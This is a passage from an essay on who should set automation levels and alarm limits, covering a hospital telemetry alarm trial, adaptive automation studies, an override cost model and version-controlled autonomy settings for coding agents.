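Several people can also share the decision, as in the alarm project at Boston Medical Center that Deborah Whalen and colleagues described in 2014. According to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014), a cardiology unit with 28 monitored patients had more than 12,500 audible alarms a day, or about one every seven seconds. Many were low-level warnings that stopped when the reading returned to normal, so nurses often waited for them to end.

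ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, from a patient-safety organisation, explains what the hospital changed for a six-week trial:

- With doctors' support, a task force lowered the default limit for a slow heartbeat from 50 to 45 beats per minute and raised the limit for a fast one from 120 to 130.
- Some warnings became silent messages on the screen. Others became "crisis" alarms that staff had to answer immediately.
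- If a crisis alarm was not clinically significant, the nurse could adjust that patient's limits. A second nurse had to endorse the change, and a doctor's order followed later.
- Staff replaced the patients' electrodes every 24 hours to reduce false readings.

Audible alarms fell by 89%, from nearly 90,000 a week to just under 10,000, or from about 450 per patient per day to about 50. The share of nursing staff who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%, and the hospital extended the approach to its other units.

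ECRI reports no negative impact on patient safety, and America's Essential Hospitals reports no incidents involving cardiac alarms after the project began. This is only mildly reassuring. Even if the new settings caused one serious miss every 400 patient-days, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in six weeks with 28 patients, or about 1,200 patient-days. Incident reports also leave out anything that nobody noticed.

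The trial had no control group and changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Some of the reduction came from making alarms silent, which spares nurses the noise but requires them to look at the screen.

Changing the defaults alone may not be enough. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, tried new defaults and standard training in an intensive care unit and concluded that these did not improve alarm fatigue enough. The Boston unit also required nurses to answer every audible alarm and let them correct the limits that caused needless ones. These differences may explain its better result, although the two units also had different kinds of patients.

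Alarm counts are a poor measure of success. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), a review, warns that fewer alarms are not enough if important signals arrive late or staff have to watch patients more closely by hand. For example, the gynaecological unit's estimates assumed alarms at a heart rate of 35 and a systolic blood pressure of 75, but anaesthesiologists in a survey considered limits of about 48 and 86 reasonable. A hospital that looked only at the number of alarms would prefer the unit's looser limits.

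Shared authority does most to support the premises that operators know enough and choose well. The task force had data on the whole unit, the nurse knew the patient, and a colleague could object to a poor choice. The doctor's order also left a record for the rest of the team. But every change took a second nurse's time, which is hardest to spare on a busy night. Letting the doctor's order come after the change avoided a longer delay.

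### Machine-set levels

With adaptive automation, the operator does not have to choose the level of automation. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) consider that task a potential intrusion on overtaxed pilots. A machine can also react to something the operator has not noticed.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared changing levels of automation with fixed automation or manual work. Changing levels improved performance by about 0.35 and safety-related measures by about 0.30, and reduced workload by about 0.50, measured in Hedges' g (roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations). The user changed the level in some studies and the machine did in others, so the averages support flexible automation but don't show that the machine should control the level.

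Direct comparisons between letting operators set the automation level and letting software set it show only small differences. In one process-control experiment that Johnson discusses, with 36 participants, neither arrangement clearly led to better performance. People who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. When the software changed the level in response to their performance, participants reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. In an Air Force experiment, people who set the level were slightly better at noticing changes on a separate task but slightly slower at analysing images, perhaps because choosing a level took time.

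The machine's rule for changing levels matters a lot. Johnson found that rules based on the operator's performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits. One such rule in the Air Force experiments raised the level more often than it lowered it, so it tended to keep people at high automation, where they are more likely to stop checking. Operators drift in much the same way when they set the level themselves. The researchers corrected the rule by making it easier for the software to lower the level.

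Part of the benefit may come from changing the automation level at all, regardless of what triggers the change. In another Air Force experiment, with 24 people, the level changed based on performance for one group and elapsed time for the other. The two groups performed about equally well, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference.

Mathematical proof can make a machine's choices safer, but only if its assumptions about people hold. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) presents a way to compute when a car should intervene so that it never reaches an unsafe state. The guarantee holds only if the driver behaves like the model, which the software learns from a simulated driver, so it does not cover a real driver who does something the simulated one never did.

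Letting the machine set the level of automation is most useful when it receives the relevant information first and the operator is too busy to act on it. However, the machine's settings don't reflect local knowledge that no sensor measures, and they can leave the operator unsure who is doing what. Johnson recommends that systems display why the level changed and let people override it quickly.

### When an override is worth its cost

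An override also has costs. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, model a person and a machine that share a goal, with only one of them in control at a time. Suppose the machine is in control, and let

- D be the benefit of having the person in control from now on
- h be the cost of switching for the person, such as the effort of refocusing
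- a be the cost of switching for the machine
- p be the probability that the person's attempt to override takes effect.

For a single decision, leaving the machine in control gains nothing. If only the person tries to override it, the expected gain is pD − h. If the machine also requests the handover, the switch is certain and the gain is D − h − a.

Overriding alone is better than doing nothing if D > h/p, and better than a joint handover if D < a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

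p > h / (h + a)

If h is 3 and a is 2, p must be above 0.6. With a benefit D of 4.5, an attentive operator with a p of 0.8 gains 0.6 by overriding alone, while a joint handover loses 0.5. For a tired operator with a p of 0.3 and the same D, both options lose, so the machine should stay in control. If D rises to 8, the tired operator's override still loses, by 0.6, but a joint handover gains 3.

When a lot is at stake, a low chance of a successful override is a reason to have the machine ask for help instead of waiting for the person to step in. A low chance of success therefore does not always justify leaving the machine in control. Improving the handover request may also help more than making the override button more prominent.

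Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a target height. The model's switching rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, had a cost of 55.3. It switched less often than the model's rule, but probably at the wrong times, since the simulation assigns a higher cost to switching when the drone is far off target.

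These numbers are weak evidence about real operators. The descent lasted three seconds, and control switched an average of 1.8 times in that period, much too fast for a person. The model also requires a value for p, which Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating from how often the operator has overridden the machine. But an operator who rarely intervenes may be inattentive, or the machine may usually be right.

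The inequality is still useful for deciding what to measure. A team that wants to rely on overrides should find out how long its operators take to regain control and how often they succeed, preferably in drills where the machine is known to be wrong.

### Autonomy levels as versioned decisions

A team can treat a setting as a shared decision no matter who chooses it. Programmers treat code this way by using version control, which stores every change with its author and date and can restore earlier versions.

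Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, propose governing coding agents through version-controlled specifications. They argue that when each developer directs an agent through private conversations, reviewers cannot see the reasoning behind a change and successors cannot take over the work. They cite an industry report on more than 10,000 developers that found AI adoption was associated with 98% more merged code changes but 91% longer review times.

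The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that autonomy levels are now largely a matter of personal habit, so they are good candidates for the kind of review that chemical plants give lasting changes to alarms. A team could keep a file that lists what the agent may do alone, what needs approval, who agreed to this and why. A colleague would review each change before it took effect.

For the drone team, an entry might read: "Flotation drops need approval. Changed on 3 May from a thirty-second veto because boats are now in the area. Review on 10 May." The evening operator would learn the setting and the reason for it, which would help restore common ground. Anyone analysing the team's results could also tell which rule applied to each drop.

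Versioning mainly addresses effects that spread beyond the operator, and a reviewer may also catch a poor choice. But it does not give the reviewer local knowledge, and waiting for review could be disastrous during a flood. The team would therefore need an emergency rule, such as letting the operator make a temporary change at once and having a second person review it afterwards.

The system also has to take its level from the file. If operators change the level on a screen and update the file later, the two will soon differ, and a wrong record may be worse than none. Such mismatches are easier to avoid with coding agents, which can read their permissions from a file, than with older bedside monitors that staff adjust by hand.

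Teams also need a common vocabulary, since "semi-autonomous" can mean to one person that the operator approves the machine's actions and to another that the operator can veto them. *Designing by Degree* (2026) proposes combining levels of automation with reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide their work. Neither this proposal nor the one by Díaz and colleagues has much supporting evidence yet. Díaz and colleagues rely mostly on practitioners' reports, talks and tools, and present their work as a first step that still needs testing.
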